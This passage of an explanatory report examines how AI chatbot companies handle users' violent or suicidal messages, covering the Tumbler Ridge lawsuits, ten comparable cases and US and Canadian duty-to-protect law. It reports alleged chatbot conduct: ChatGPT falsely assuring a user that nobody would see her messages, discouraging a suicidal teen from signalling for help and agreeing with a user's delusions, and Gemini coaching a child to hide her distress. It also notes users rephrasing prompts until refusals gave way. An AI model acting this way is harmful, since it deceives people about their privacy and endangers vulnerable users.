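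The complaints also quote more direct statements (Johnson, 2026, *‘Barbie with a body count’*). In spring 2025, before the ban, Van Rootselaar allegedly wrote that she thought about carrying out a mass casualty attack. When ChatGPT replied that dark thoughts without intent were common, she answered that she enjoyed hers and sometimes thought about acting on them, adding, "I just haven't." In other exchanges, she allegedly said she had access to firearms, discussed possible targets in two Canadian cities and wrote that she was going to attack one of those targets, a shopping mall.

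If she wrote about the mall before June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers may have had a place, access to weapons and a statement of intent, with only the timing missing. The company's explanation would then look much weaker. If she wrote about it later, from the second account, the message has no bearing on the June decision, and the question would be why nobody at OpenAI acted on such a plain message.

In the exchange about the mall, the chatbot allegedly told her it was not calling the police and agreed that she could tell it anything without anyone knowing. That was wrong, because OpenAI could read her messages, and its staff had debated or would soon debate whether to pass them on. Such assurances may help reviewers by drawing out more candid messages, but they also mislead users about who might read what they write.

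### OpenAI's defence

In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. According to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), the company argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection under the US First Amendment as books and video games. It also denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The court has not yet decided whether a company can be negligent for failing to warn.

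In a less redacted version of the motion, released on 7 December, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. The company said ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which takes them from an article about the motion by the technology news site TechCrunch, and in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. They are OpenAI's own counts, given without the number of prompts that ChatGPT answered.

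The counts are compatible with what Follman and the plaintiffs describe, because a chatbot can refuse 1,800 requests and still comply with the next one, especially if the user keeps rephrasing. They also help the plaintiffs, since so many refusals suggest that the software repeatedly detected something wrong in these conversations. The plaintiffs can ask why that did not bring the case back to a human reviewer. That question is harder for OpenAI to answer if many of the refusals came from the second account.

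ChatGPT advised the user to find help 500 times, without visible effect. According to Corley, she had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The images of self-harm she uploaded suggest that she was a danger to herself as well as to others, so her case, like Peter's, probably combined both risks. The police already knew of her mental health problems, but OpenAI did not tell them what she was writing.

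The plaintiffs also claim that changes to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI disputes this, saying that after several safer replies the user complained about the new version and said she would switch to other AI tools. IT之家 reports that, according to OpenAI, her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after that message. If that is right, stricter replies may have reduced what she got from ChatGPT but also moved some of her conversations to tools where OpenAI could not see them.

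In early December 2026 the motions to dismiss were still awaiting a decision.

### Would a call to the police have prevented the attack?

OpenAI's software found the first account and its staff read the messages, so neither detection nor review failed in that case. What happened next depended on the company's threshold for acting. British Columbia's claim that one call could have prevented the deaths is harder to assess, because it depends on what the police would have done in the summer of 2025 and whether the effects would have lasted until February.

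Before the shooting, RCMP officers had answered several mental health calls about Van Rootselaar, and doctors had admitted her to hospital more than once under the province's Mental Health Act. Police last visited the home in spring 2025 over concerns that included self-harm, the same season she allegedly told ChatGPT about her violent thoughts. On an earlier visit, officers had taken guns from the house and later returned them at the lawful owner's request.

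So if OpenAI had contacted the RCMP, officers could have connected its message to a young person with a history of mental illness and guns in the home. OpenAI's reviewers had no way of knowing about the visits or the seizure, nor did the police know about the chats, and each group's evidence would have made the other's more alarming. As with Colin's message, some facts relevant to credibility were not in the chats.

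The most concrete difference a call to police might have made concerns the seized guns. A relative has said that they were returned about a month before the shooting. If that is correct, officers might have opposed the return if OpenAI's warning had already been in their file.

The history of the weapons is disputed. The RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main gun used at the school. But the FBI's complaint describes a rifle that Canadian police had once confiscated, and it includes Bryant's statement that Van Rootselaar stole guns and ammunition from the family's safe (The Canadian Press, *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP*, 2026). A later court filing contains the claim that the RCMP returned a gun used in the attack (Global News, *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). The RCMP's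 commissioner has declined to release details while the investigation continues (Bronskill, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*, 2026).

A call also might not have been enough. Doctors had already treated Van Rootselaar in hospital and police had removed guns from her home, but neither step ended the danger permanently. Officers who visited in June 2025 might have found a teenager who denied everything and a mother with a valid firearms licence. The messages to Bryant did not begin until five months later. Another hospital stay might have changed the course of her illness, but she might also have been discharged long before February.

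## What do the other known cases show?

OpenAI at least read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages and closed her account. In several other cases that ended in a death, the chatbot recommended outside help, and the company is not known to have done anything more. In a few other cases, a company reported a user to the police, and the user later described the message as a joke, an angry outburst or a diary entry.

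The table compares ten cases. Most of its details about Adam Raine, Emma and Jonathan Gavalas are allegations from complaints that their families filed in court.

| Case | What the user wrote | What the company's systems registered | Step taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16, California | Talk of suicide over several months | 377 messages flagged for self-harm (alleged) | Advice to seek help | Suicide in April 2025; his parents sued OpenAI |
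| "Emma", 13, North Carolina | Plans for her suicide and funeral (alleged) | Not public; her school's software flagged a document | No alert from Google (alleged) | School staff and her parents stepped in; the family sued Google |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 36, Florida | Delusions, an armed mission, then suicide (alleged) | 38 flags in five weeks (alleged) | Crisis line, according to Google; no restriction (alleged) | Suicide in October 2025; his father sued Google |
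| Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, Connecticut | Belief that his mother was plotting against him | Not public | Some advice to seek outside help | Killed his mother and himself in August 2025 |
| Florida State University suspect | Questions about guns, crowds and reactions to a shooting | Not public | None known before the attack | Two people killed in April 2025 |
| Woman in Florida | That she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office | Messages flagged, then read by reviewers | Police referral | Arrest and a felony charge in September 2026 |
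| Man in Oklahoma | That he would bring a pistol to Anthropic's office | Not public | Police referral; account left open | He still uses Claude |
| User in San Francisco | That he or she would bomb Anthropic's office that afternoon | Not public | Helpline, then police referral the next day | No attack |
| User who named Anthropic's chief executive | That he had a rifle and a target | Not public | Police referral and ban | No arrest by early September 2026 |
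| Man in South Korea | That he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Not public | Referral to the FBI | Police visited and found no explosives |

### Missed self-harm

Adam Raine died after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April.

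The flags don't mean that anyone at OpenAI read the messages. Adam's parents complain mainly that the flags led to no action. The software did not end a conversation, alert them or pass him to a human. They also allege that when he wrote about leaving a sign in his room so that someone would try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had breached OpenAI's terms by getting around the chatbot's safeguards, and that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using it. No court had tested either side's account at that point.

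The two accounts disagree about who is to blame but are compatible on what OpenAI did. It intervened often, always through the chatbot's replies. In Adam's case, then, the claim that companies act readily on self-harm is true only at the lowest level of escalation. The chatbot advised Adam a hundred times to seek help, but he was sixteen and in no state to act on the advice, and none of those messages went to his parents.

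In April 2025, OpenAI had no system for alerting a contact. On the day Adam's parents sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Under the current system, his parents might be alerted, but only if they had linked their account to his.

A more recent complaint describes a suicide that adults prevented. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) covers the case of a 13-year-old her lawyers call Emma. Her family alleges that she reached Gemini through the search engine on her school laptop and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March 2026. Gemini allegedly persuaded her that she had serious psychological disorders and coached her on hiding her distress from her family. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers, adds that she never looked for the chatbot, which appeared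 one day in Google search.

On 13 February Emma allegedly started a document titled "Funeral" and worked on it with Gemini's help. The school's monitoring software flagged the document on 17 March and sent a crisis alert, and school staff intervened. Emma's mother, who was away, logged into the school account and watched her write a suicide note while her father went to her. According to the complaint, Google's products never issued an alert.

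The school's software took more than a month to flag a document with an obvious title, so it was almost certainly no better a detector than Google could build. It was more useful because it alerted adults who could reach the child. Even a very sensitive detector would not have helped Emma if it had only shown her another message.

### Danger to the user and to others

The case of Jonathan Gavalas is harder to classify, because he was allegedly a danger to strangers before he was a danger to himself. His father sued in March 2026, alleging in *Gavalas v. Google* that his son came to believe Gemini was a conscious being and his wife, and that the chatbot gave him missions. On one mission, he allegedly drove to a site near Miami's airport, armed with knives, to intercept a truck that never came. A few days later he killed himself, allegedly with Gemini's encouragement.

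According to the father, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. The defence in Adam Raine's case was also that the chatbot kept recommending help.

A crisis line is meant for someone who may hurt himself, and it did nothing to protect whoever might have been driving the truck. If the father's account is right, Gavalas went further than Colin, because he had a weapon and travelled to a place. A reviewer who read those messages that day would have had good evidence that the danger was imminent and credible, but would have found nothing in Google's published rules about when to call the police.

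OpenAI had less to act on in the Connecticut case. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the home they shared in Greenwich. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reviewed videos he had posted of his conversations with ChatGPT. In them he described a conspiracy against him, and the chatbot often agreed, including when he claimed his mother had tried to poison him. It once suggested that he contact emergency services, but as the supposed victim of the poisoning.

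Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. The conversations Soelberg published contain no plan to kill his mother or himself, and the estate complained that OpenAI had refused to hand over the rest. So nobody outside the company can tell whether its software flagged him or what he wrote in his last conversations.

If the unpublished chats resemble the published ones, Soelberg met neither of OpenAI's tests. He had not talked of suicide, which might have led to a helpline referral, or threatened anyone, which might have led to a police report. The warning sign was a delusion about someone he lived with. Peter's message at least mentions the children and a day. To catch a case like Soelberg's, a company would have to send chats for human review when a user has a fixed false belief about a named person, and the chatbot would have to stop agreeing with that belief. Alerting a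 contact might not have been safe, because a man's closest relative may be the person he fears.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. According to chat logs from the criminal case, the suspect, a 20-year-old student, had used ChatGPT heavily. On the day of the attack he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university and when its student union was busiest. He had also asked about guns. OpenAI said that after the shooting it found an account it believed to be his and gave the information to the police.

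Several people have sued over the FSU shooting. Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed a federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The widow of one of the dead makes a similar claim and has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Florida's suit, filed in June, also cites the shooting.

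OpenAI answers that it "could not have known" about the plan and that it owed nobody a warning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It cannot make the first argument in the same form in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its staff had read the attacker's messages and debated them.

"Could not have known" might mean that the suspect's messages did not reveal a plan even when read together, or that no person or software at OpenAI read them together. A new student could innocently ask when the student union is busiest, and a criminology student could ask how the public reacts to campus shootings. The two questions become alarming when the same person asks both on the same day, after asking about guns. None of the three questions states an intention, so a filter that looks for threats could let all of them through.

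A reviewer with the whole history might still have hesitated to refer the user to the police. But lesser measures would have suited such a case, including refusing to answer the question about crowds. The restrictions on information about past attacks and weapons that OpenAI announced in October 2026 address this kind of conversation, and they don't depend on finding out what the user intends.

### A diary entry and a felony charge

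The arrest in Florida in September 2026 may have been a false alarm or a referral that worked. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the times of the two messages in the arrest report. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, the woman allegedly told Claude she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office "right the [expletive] now". At 1:07 a.m. the next day, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance", that she was done and that she had got a new gun that day.

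Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and the company's reviewers read them. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), the reviewers judged the threat credible and reported it. Deputies arrested the 30-year-old woman at her home without incident. She told investigators that she used Claude like a diary.

Almost all of this comes from the police. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared on 5 October, and it did not immediately answer Dellinger's questions. It has therefore given no public account of which facts persuaded its reviewers or when they first opened the conversation.

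The messages would probably have met OpenAI's test. They named a target, gave a time and mentioned a weapon, which is more than Colin's message does. But by the following night reviewers also had a reason to doubt the threat, because she had written in the first message that she would attack at once, and twenty hours later she was still at home typing. Her claim to have a new gun was a reason to take the threat seriously. Whether the referral was right depends a good deal on whether she had really bought one, which a reviewer at Anthropic could not have checked.

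Her account was also still open after her first message, so if anyone read that message on the morning she sent it, they did not ban her. That may have been sensible, because her second message contained the most worrying fact in the case, and Anthropic would not have seen it if it had banned her. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account and could no longer see what the attacker would have written there.

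Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, which carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. No outcome has been reported. TechSpot notes that the Florida statute requires the writer to send or post the threat in a way that lets another person view it. She wrote to a machine, and other people saw her words because Anthropic's reviewers opened them. A prosecutor could argue that this meets the requirement because Anthropic's terms allow human review, while a defence lawyer could argue that someone who thinks she is writing a diary isn't threatening anybody.

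If the charge holds, passing on a private chat can supply the evidence for a serious crime that consists of the chat itself. If it fails, the referral will in practice have led to an arrest and a check on whether she was dangerous. A welfare check might have established whether she was dangerous with less harm to her, though officers would have had reason to be wary of going to the home of someone who says she has a new gun and hates the sheriff.

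### When the company is the target

Most of the other publicly known referrals involve threats against Anthropic. In these cases, Anthropic both decides whether the threat is credible and employs the people under threat.

The San Francisco Focal describes a user who told Claude on 29 July 2026 that they would take explosives to the company's office that afternoon. The user demanded that Claude call the emergency number and added, "I'm not in crisis." Claude still answered this threat to other people with a suicide helpline, a measure designed for self-harm, and an emergency number. Anthropic went to the police the next day. By then the time of the threatened attack had passed, and the analyst who spoke to officers said he did not find the threat credible, since no attack had taken place.

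A month earlier, a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check, found a criminal history involving violence and judged the threat credible, although the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do" and that it had never closed his account.

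In August another user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The employee who reported this was not worried for his own safety and wanted the incident documented. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic contacted the police at nine the following Tuesday. It also banned the account. A spokesperson called this "our safeguards process working as intended". The man said he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police had not arrested him.

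Account restriction and police referral did not go together in these two cases. Anthropic banned the man whose threat its employee played down, while the man whose threat it took seriously says he kept his access. The company may have had reasons it has not given. It may have wanted to keep watching the man in Oklahoma, or different teams may have handled a support chat and an ordinary conversation.

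The delays also make it hard to see these reports as emergency responses. A report that arrives a day after a threatened bombing, or four days after a threat to shoot someone, can help the police build a file or find a repeat offender, but it can't do much to prevent an imminent attack. Anthropic's terms don't require a threat to be imminent, and its staff seem to have used some of these referrals to put a threat on record.

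Anthropic had reasons for caution. Brinsa notes that, days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. The American Prospect quotes the company as saying that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" so that it can catch escalation early. Several people whom Anthropic reported to the police were already on its security team's list. This kind of continuing monitoring might have helped at Tumbler Ridge. Anthropic has described it as protection for its own staff and has not said whether it does the same for people like Dave.

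The clearest false alarm so far comes from South Korea. On 24 November 2026, a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul, told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查* (林 and 杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic promptly gave the conversation and his details to the FBI, which passed them to the Korean police. Officers traced him through his IP address and arrived on 2 December, with a special unit standing by.

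The police found no explosives. The man said he had lost his temper because Claude's answers annoyed him. The police concluded that he posed no real danger and did not open a formal case, but they were still considering whether a threat made only in a private chat is punishable. A Florida court may have to consider a similar question. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) calls the visit a raid. A single angry message had led to a response from a company and police forces in two countries, including a search for bombs, and eight days passed before anyone learned that the man had no means of carrying out his threat.

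### Why these cases are not typical

The ten cases above reached the press because someone died, sued, went to court or appeared in police records that a reporter obtained. Cases that a company handles successfully usually don't become public, so these ten show how a company can fail but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide too. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reports that the total includes thirty new suits over Tumbler Ridge, so more than half of the complaints may concern one attack. In October eight American states sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states used the same lawyers and that their complaints contained long identical passages.

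Even less is publicly known about police referrals. In early October, in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, Downing (2026) counted the woman's conversation as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. The public knows almost nothing about what happened to the people in OpenAI's 200-odd referrals, including how many were dangerous and how many were visited by police over a short story or a bad mood. The impression that Anthropic calls the police more readily than other companies comes largely from one city's police records and from threats against its own staff.

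The bias is more one-sided for self-harm, because deaths are more likely to become known than notices, whether helpful or needless. If Ruth's sister gets a notice, rings her and stays the night, neither of them will make it public. If the notice was needless, they may be embarrassed and tell nobody. Even a death becomes known as a missed case only if the family finds the conversations and makes them public, so an unknown number of missed cases are hidden too. Emma's case, in which an alert reached adults in time, became public only because her family sued the company that had not sent one.

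## What must therapists do when a patient threatens suicide or violence?

In its defence against the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI denied having the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens someone. That duty, known as the duty to protect, arose from a killing in California in 1969. Courts and legislatures have disagreed ever since about who owes it, to whom, and how a therapist can meet it. Most have not required therapists to warn the family of a patient who talks of suicide, though therapists have other obligations to that patient.

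### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969 a student, Prosenjit Poddar, was seeing a psychologist, Lawrence Moore, at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), decided by the Supreme Court of California, the parents of the victim, Tatiana Tarasoff, alleged that Poddar told Moore he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. Poddar did not name her, they said, but Moore could readily have identified her as their daughter.

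Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore told the campus police, first in conversation and then in a letter to their chief. Officers took Poddar into custody, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The director of psychiatry at Moore's hospital then asked the police to return the letter, and told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes and not to try to hold Poddar for treatment. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and on 27 October, soon after she returned, Poddar killed her.

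Moore had told the police, which is what many people wish OpenAI had done in June 2025. The officers judged the danger by how Poddar seemed that day, and the woman he had threatened to kill never learned of the threat.

Her parents sued the therapists, the university and the police. American law does not generally require people to control someone else's behaviour or to warn those it endangers. It makes an exception for anyone who has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, and the court found that a therapist has one with a patient. In its first ruling, in 1974, the court described a duty to warn. After protests, it reheard the case and in 1976 described a duty to protect. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.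 That may mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, calling the police or taking other steps.

The court did not decide whether Moore and his colleagues had been negligent. It let the parents amend their complaint and pursue it against the therapists but not the police, who had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

The American Psychiatric Association had argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only the ordinary skill of their profession, and that a warning harms a patient far less than confinement does. A year earlier, it had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. It allowed warnings on weaker evidence, and accepted needless ones as "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that other warnings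 might save. That reasoning gives less support to police referrals, which can harm a person far more than a warning does, as the felony charge in Florida shows.

Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had predicted the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for predictions they should have made but didn't.

The court also said that therapists should not routinely reveal threats, because patients often make threats but rarely carry them out. When therapists must reveal one, it said, they should do so discreetly and protect the patient's privacy as far as the danger allows.

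### How far the duty reaches

California soon narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender with a known tendency to attack small children, and within a day he killed a neighbour's child. The court found no duty to warn because the child was one of a large group of possible targets and could not have been identified as the specific target. *Volk v. DeMeerleer Study* (Kuszler and Price, 2018), written for Washington's state legislature, traces this line of cases.

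California's legislature adopted a similar limit in 1985. Under the current text of section 43.92, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a therapist can be liable only if the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police about the threat is immune from a lawsuit.

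The section does not mention imminence. If Colin told a Californian therapist that he would attack Dave next spring, the duty could still arise, whereas the threat might not meet OpenAI's test for a police referral until much closer to the date. But the section requires an identifiable victim, so it could exclude some threats that OpenAI's test would cover, such as a plan to shoot strangers in an unnamed shopping mall.

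In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a Californian appeal court held that a threat passed on by a patient's close relative can trigger the duty. Gene Colello, who was depressed after a break-up, told his father that he was thinking of harming Keith Ewing, his former girlfriend's new partner. The father told Colello's therapist, David Goldstein, who encouraged Colello to enter hospital and then urged the hospital not to discharge him. The hospital discharged him anyway, and a day later he killed Ewing and himself. The court allowed the case against Goldstein to go ahead, holding that arranging a hospital stay had not been enough to fulfil the duty.

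The legislature has since made clear that a warning is not the only acceptable step. *No duty to warn in California* (Weinstock, Bonnici and colleagues, 2014) explains that a therapist may protect the victim in another way, and that a plaintiff would have to prove that choice negligent. However, a gun law that took effect in 2014 requires therapists to report a patient's identity to the police within 24 hours whenever the duty to protect arises, so that the patient can be kept from having guns. *The Ever-Evolving Duty to Protect in California* (Weinstock, Darby and colleagues, 2015), which describes this requirement, reports that it had gone virtually unnoticed and that it is unclear whether it covers a threat that first seemed serious but turned out to be passing anger.

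Washington's supreme court went further in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), holding that a therapist's duty extends to any foreseeable victim, even if the patient has threatened nobody. In that case, a psychiatric outpatient had killed his former girlfriend and her son and then himself, without ever voicing a threat against them to his psychiatrist. Kuszler and Price found only one other state, Wisconsin, with a rule this broad. Such a rule requires therapists to guess at dangers their patients have not mentioned, but a narrower one would not cover someone like Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose published chats contained a delusion about his mother and no threat to her.

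Texas reached the opposite conclusion in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999). A patient had told his psychiatrist that he felt like killing his stepfather but had decided not to. The psychiatrist warned nobody, and the patient killed his stepfather within a month of leaving hospital. The Texas Supreme Court refused to recognise a duty to warn, because state law allowed therapists to tell medical staff or the police about such a danger but did not require them to.

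Canada's leading case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), also concerns permission to disclose. A psychiatrist examined a man at the request of his defence lawyer and learned that he planned to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this, even though the law protects communications with a lawyer more strongly than those with a doctor. The danger had to be clear, serious and imminent, and to threaten an identifiable person or group. The court considered a threat imminent if it created a sense of urgency, even about harm some time in the future. On that reading, the eight months between the ban and the Tumbler Ridge attack would not by themselves have ruled out a referral.

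Counts of the American states that impose a duty to warn or protect vary. Kuszler and Price, who included the District of Columbia, found 34 jurisdictions with a duty, nine that leave the choice to the therapist and eight with neither. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) lists 29 states with a mandatory duty, 17 with a permissive one and four with none. The counts probably differ in part because some states are hard to classify. Some courts have only hinted at a duty, and Arizona, Delaware and Illinois have different rules for different professions, according to NCSL, an association of state legislatures.

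### The suicidal patient

The Californian courts soon had to decide whether *Tarasoff* covered suicide. Tammy Bellah killed herself in 1973 while she was a patient of the psychiatrist Daniel Greenson, and her parents argued that he should have warned them. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeal court refused to extend the duty. The court reasoned that *Tarasoff* had dealt with violence against other people, and that a duty to report suicidal thoughts could make patients less willing to speak about them.

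Under the court's ruling, a psychiatrist who knows that a patient is likely to attempt suicide must still take reasonable steps to prevent it, and failing to do so can be malpractice. Those steps may include involving the family, but the psychiatrist's duty is to the patient, whereas Moore's was to protect Tatiana Tarasoff.

In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's supreme court limited this obligation to professionals. Kenneth Nally, aged 24, had received counselling from pastors at his church before he killed himself. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no legal duty to refer a suicidal person to one. The pastors knew Nally in person, so a company whose software exchanges messages with strangers could argue that its relationship with them is even weaker, although the company, unlike the pastors, sells a product.

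The duty of care is hard to enforce in much of the country, even against professionals. *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018) reports that about half the states keep an old rule barring malpractice claims over a patient's suicide, on the theory that the suicide breaks the chain of causation.

Other parts of the law treat the two dangers alike. HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health information, lets a provider disclose what is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat to "a person or the public", and that person can be the patient. The provider may tell anyone reasonably able to prevent the harm, which could include Ruth's sister or the police. Civil commitment, the power to hold someone in hospital against their will, applies to people whose mental disorder makes them a danger to themselves or to others. The table compares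 the rules in California.

| Rule in California | Danger to the patient | Danger to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect a third party | None | Yes, after a serious threat to an identifiable victim |
| Disclosure under HIPAA | Allowed if the threat is serious and imminent | Allowed on the same terms |
| Therapist's evidence in court | Exception to confidentiality if needed to prevent the danger | The same exception |
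| First involuntary hold | Up to 72 hours | Up to 72 hours |
| Further hold after an initial 14 days of treatment | Up to 14 more days | Up to 180 more days |
| Report to police under the gun law | Not triggered by a threat of suicide alone | Within 24 hours |

New York has gone further towards treating the two dangers alike. According to NCSL, in 2013 the state began to require mental health professionals to report patients they believe may be a danger to themselves or others, and it let the police remove those patients' guns. Psychiatrists writing for MDedge, a medical news site, said the law had added about 75,000 people to a state database. So OpenAI's practice of not referring self-harm cases to the police resembles the rule in *Bellah*, but the law on therapists as a whole does not require it. A therapist may call for help for a suicidal patient who refuses it, and in New York may have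 to report that patient.

### Ruth and Colin see a therapist

If Ruth and Colin had said these things to a psychologist in California instead of typing them into ChatGPT, the psychologist would normally have told them at the first session which statements she could not keep secret.

When Ruth says that she has written the letters and doesn't think she will be here on Monday, the psychologist first asks whether she is thinking of killing herself, how she would do it, and whether she has what she needs. The psychologist also asks whether she has tried before, what is due to happen on Monday, and whether anything has stopped her so far. The letters are a bad sign because they mean that Ruth has moved from thinking about suicide to preparing for it.

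If Ruth can keep herself safe for now, she and the psychologist write a safety plan. It lists the signs that a crisis is coming, things Ruth can do to get through it, people she can ring and the number of a crisis line. It also covers how to limit her access to anything she might use to kill herself. If Ruth has been saving pills, the psychologist would ask her permission to ring her sister, who might take them away that evening. The next appointment might be tomorrow instead of next week.

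If Ruth won't agree to a plan, or the psychologist doesn't believe she will follow it, the psychologist consults a colleague and offers a voluntary hospital stay. If Ruth refuses and remains in danger, the psychologist can ask a county crisis team or the police to assess her for a 72-hour hold. The psychologist may also tell the sister without Ruth's consent. Police may therefore come to Ruth's home, but only after several other steps have failed or seemed too slow.

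The session with Colin begins much the same way. The psychologist asks who Dave is, what he reported and what Colin means by waiting for him. She asks about guns, drinking, past violence and whether Colin knows where Dave will be. *Two Cases of Feigned Homicidality* recommends that clinicians also check earlier medical records, speak to relatives, and consult an ethics committee or a lawyer if they are unsure of their legal position. Colin may say that he was furious, has no weapon and has already asked for a transfer. If this fits what the psychologist knows of him, she might conclude that he made no serious threat, and she could go on treating his anger without telling anyone.

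If Colin repeats the threat and says he has bought a gun, the therapist can still see him more often and try to get the gun out of the house. She may not be able to hospitalize him, because commitment requires a mental disorder and he may only be angry. She now has a duty to protect Dave, so she must report Colin to the police within 24 hours. She would usually warn Dave too, which gives her immunity, unless a warning seems likely to make the quarrel worse. In that case, Weinstock, Darby and colleagues advise therapists to also discourage the police from contacting the victim.

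### Did the duty save lives?

The judges in *Tarasoff* assumed that warnings would save lives. Critics replied that patients would stop confiding violent thoughts, or that therapists would avoid dangerous patients, and that patients would then commit violence that treatment might have prevented.

Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, tested this with homicide figures from 1981 to 2003. States adopted their laws in different years, so Edwards, an economist, could compare each state's homicide rate before and after the change with the rates in other states. In simplified form, the model was:

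log of homicide rate = *a* × mandatory duty + *b* × discretion to warn + other factors + state effect + year effect

The two legal terms equal 1 while a state has that law and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for national changes in crime. The other factors included unemployment, alcohol taxes, cocaine arrests and police spending. Edwards estimated *a* at about 0.05, which means that homicides were roughly 5% higher under a mandatory duty than they would have been without one. In the published version, Edwards (2014) put the increase at 0.4 killings per 100,000 people a year. Laws that allowed a warning but didn't require one had no clear effect.

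Several checks support the result. The estimate was larger for killings in which the victim and killer knew each other, the kind a therapist might be able to prevent. Mandatory duties had little or no relationship with manslaughter, robbery or car theft, so the result probably does not just reflect a general rise in crime. Homicides also did not rise in the years before a state adopted its law.

But the effect looks too large for the proposed cause. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar and the whole 5% increase came from this group, its members would have had to commit about 50% more homicides. Edwards answers that the relevant group is larger because it also includes people the laws kept out of treatment. That is possible, but the state-level data do not show whether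 any killer had avoided therapy, kept quiet in it or been turned away.

The classification of state laws is also uncertain. Edwards counts North Carolina as likely to impose a duty and Virginia as having rejected one, while Kuszler and Price classify the two states the other way round. The study period also includes the crack epidemic, and Edwards acknowledges that good national measures of it are scarce. Economists have since shown that models of this type can give misleading results when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes from year to year.

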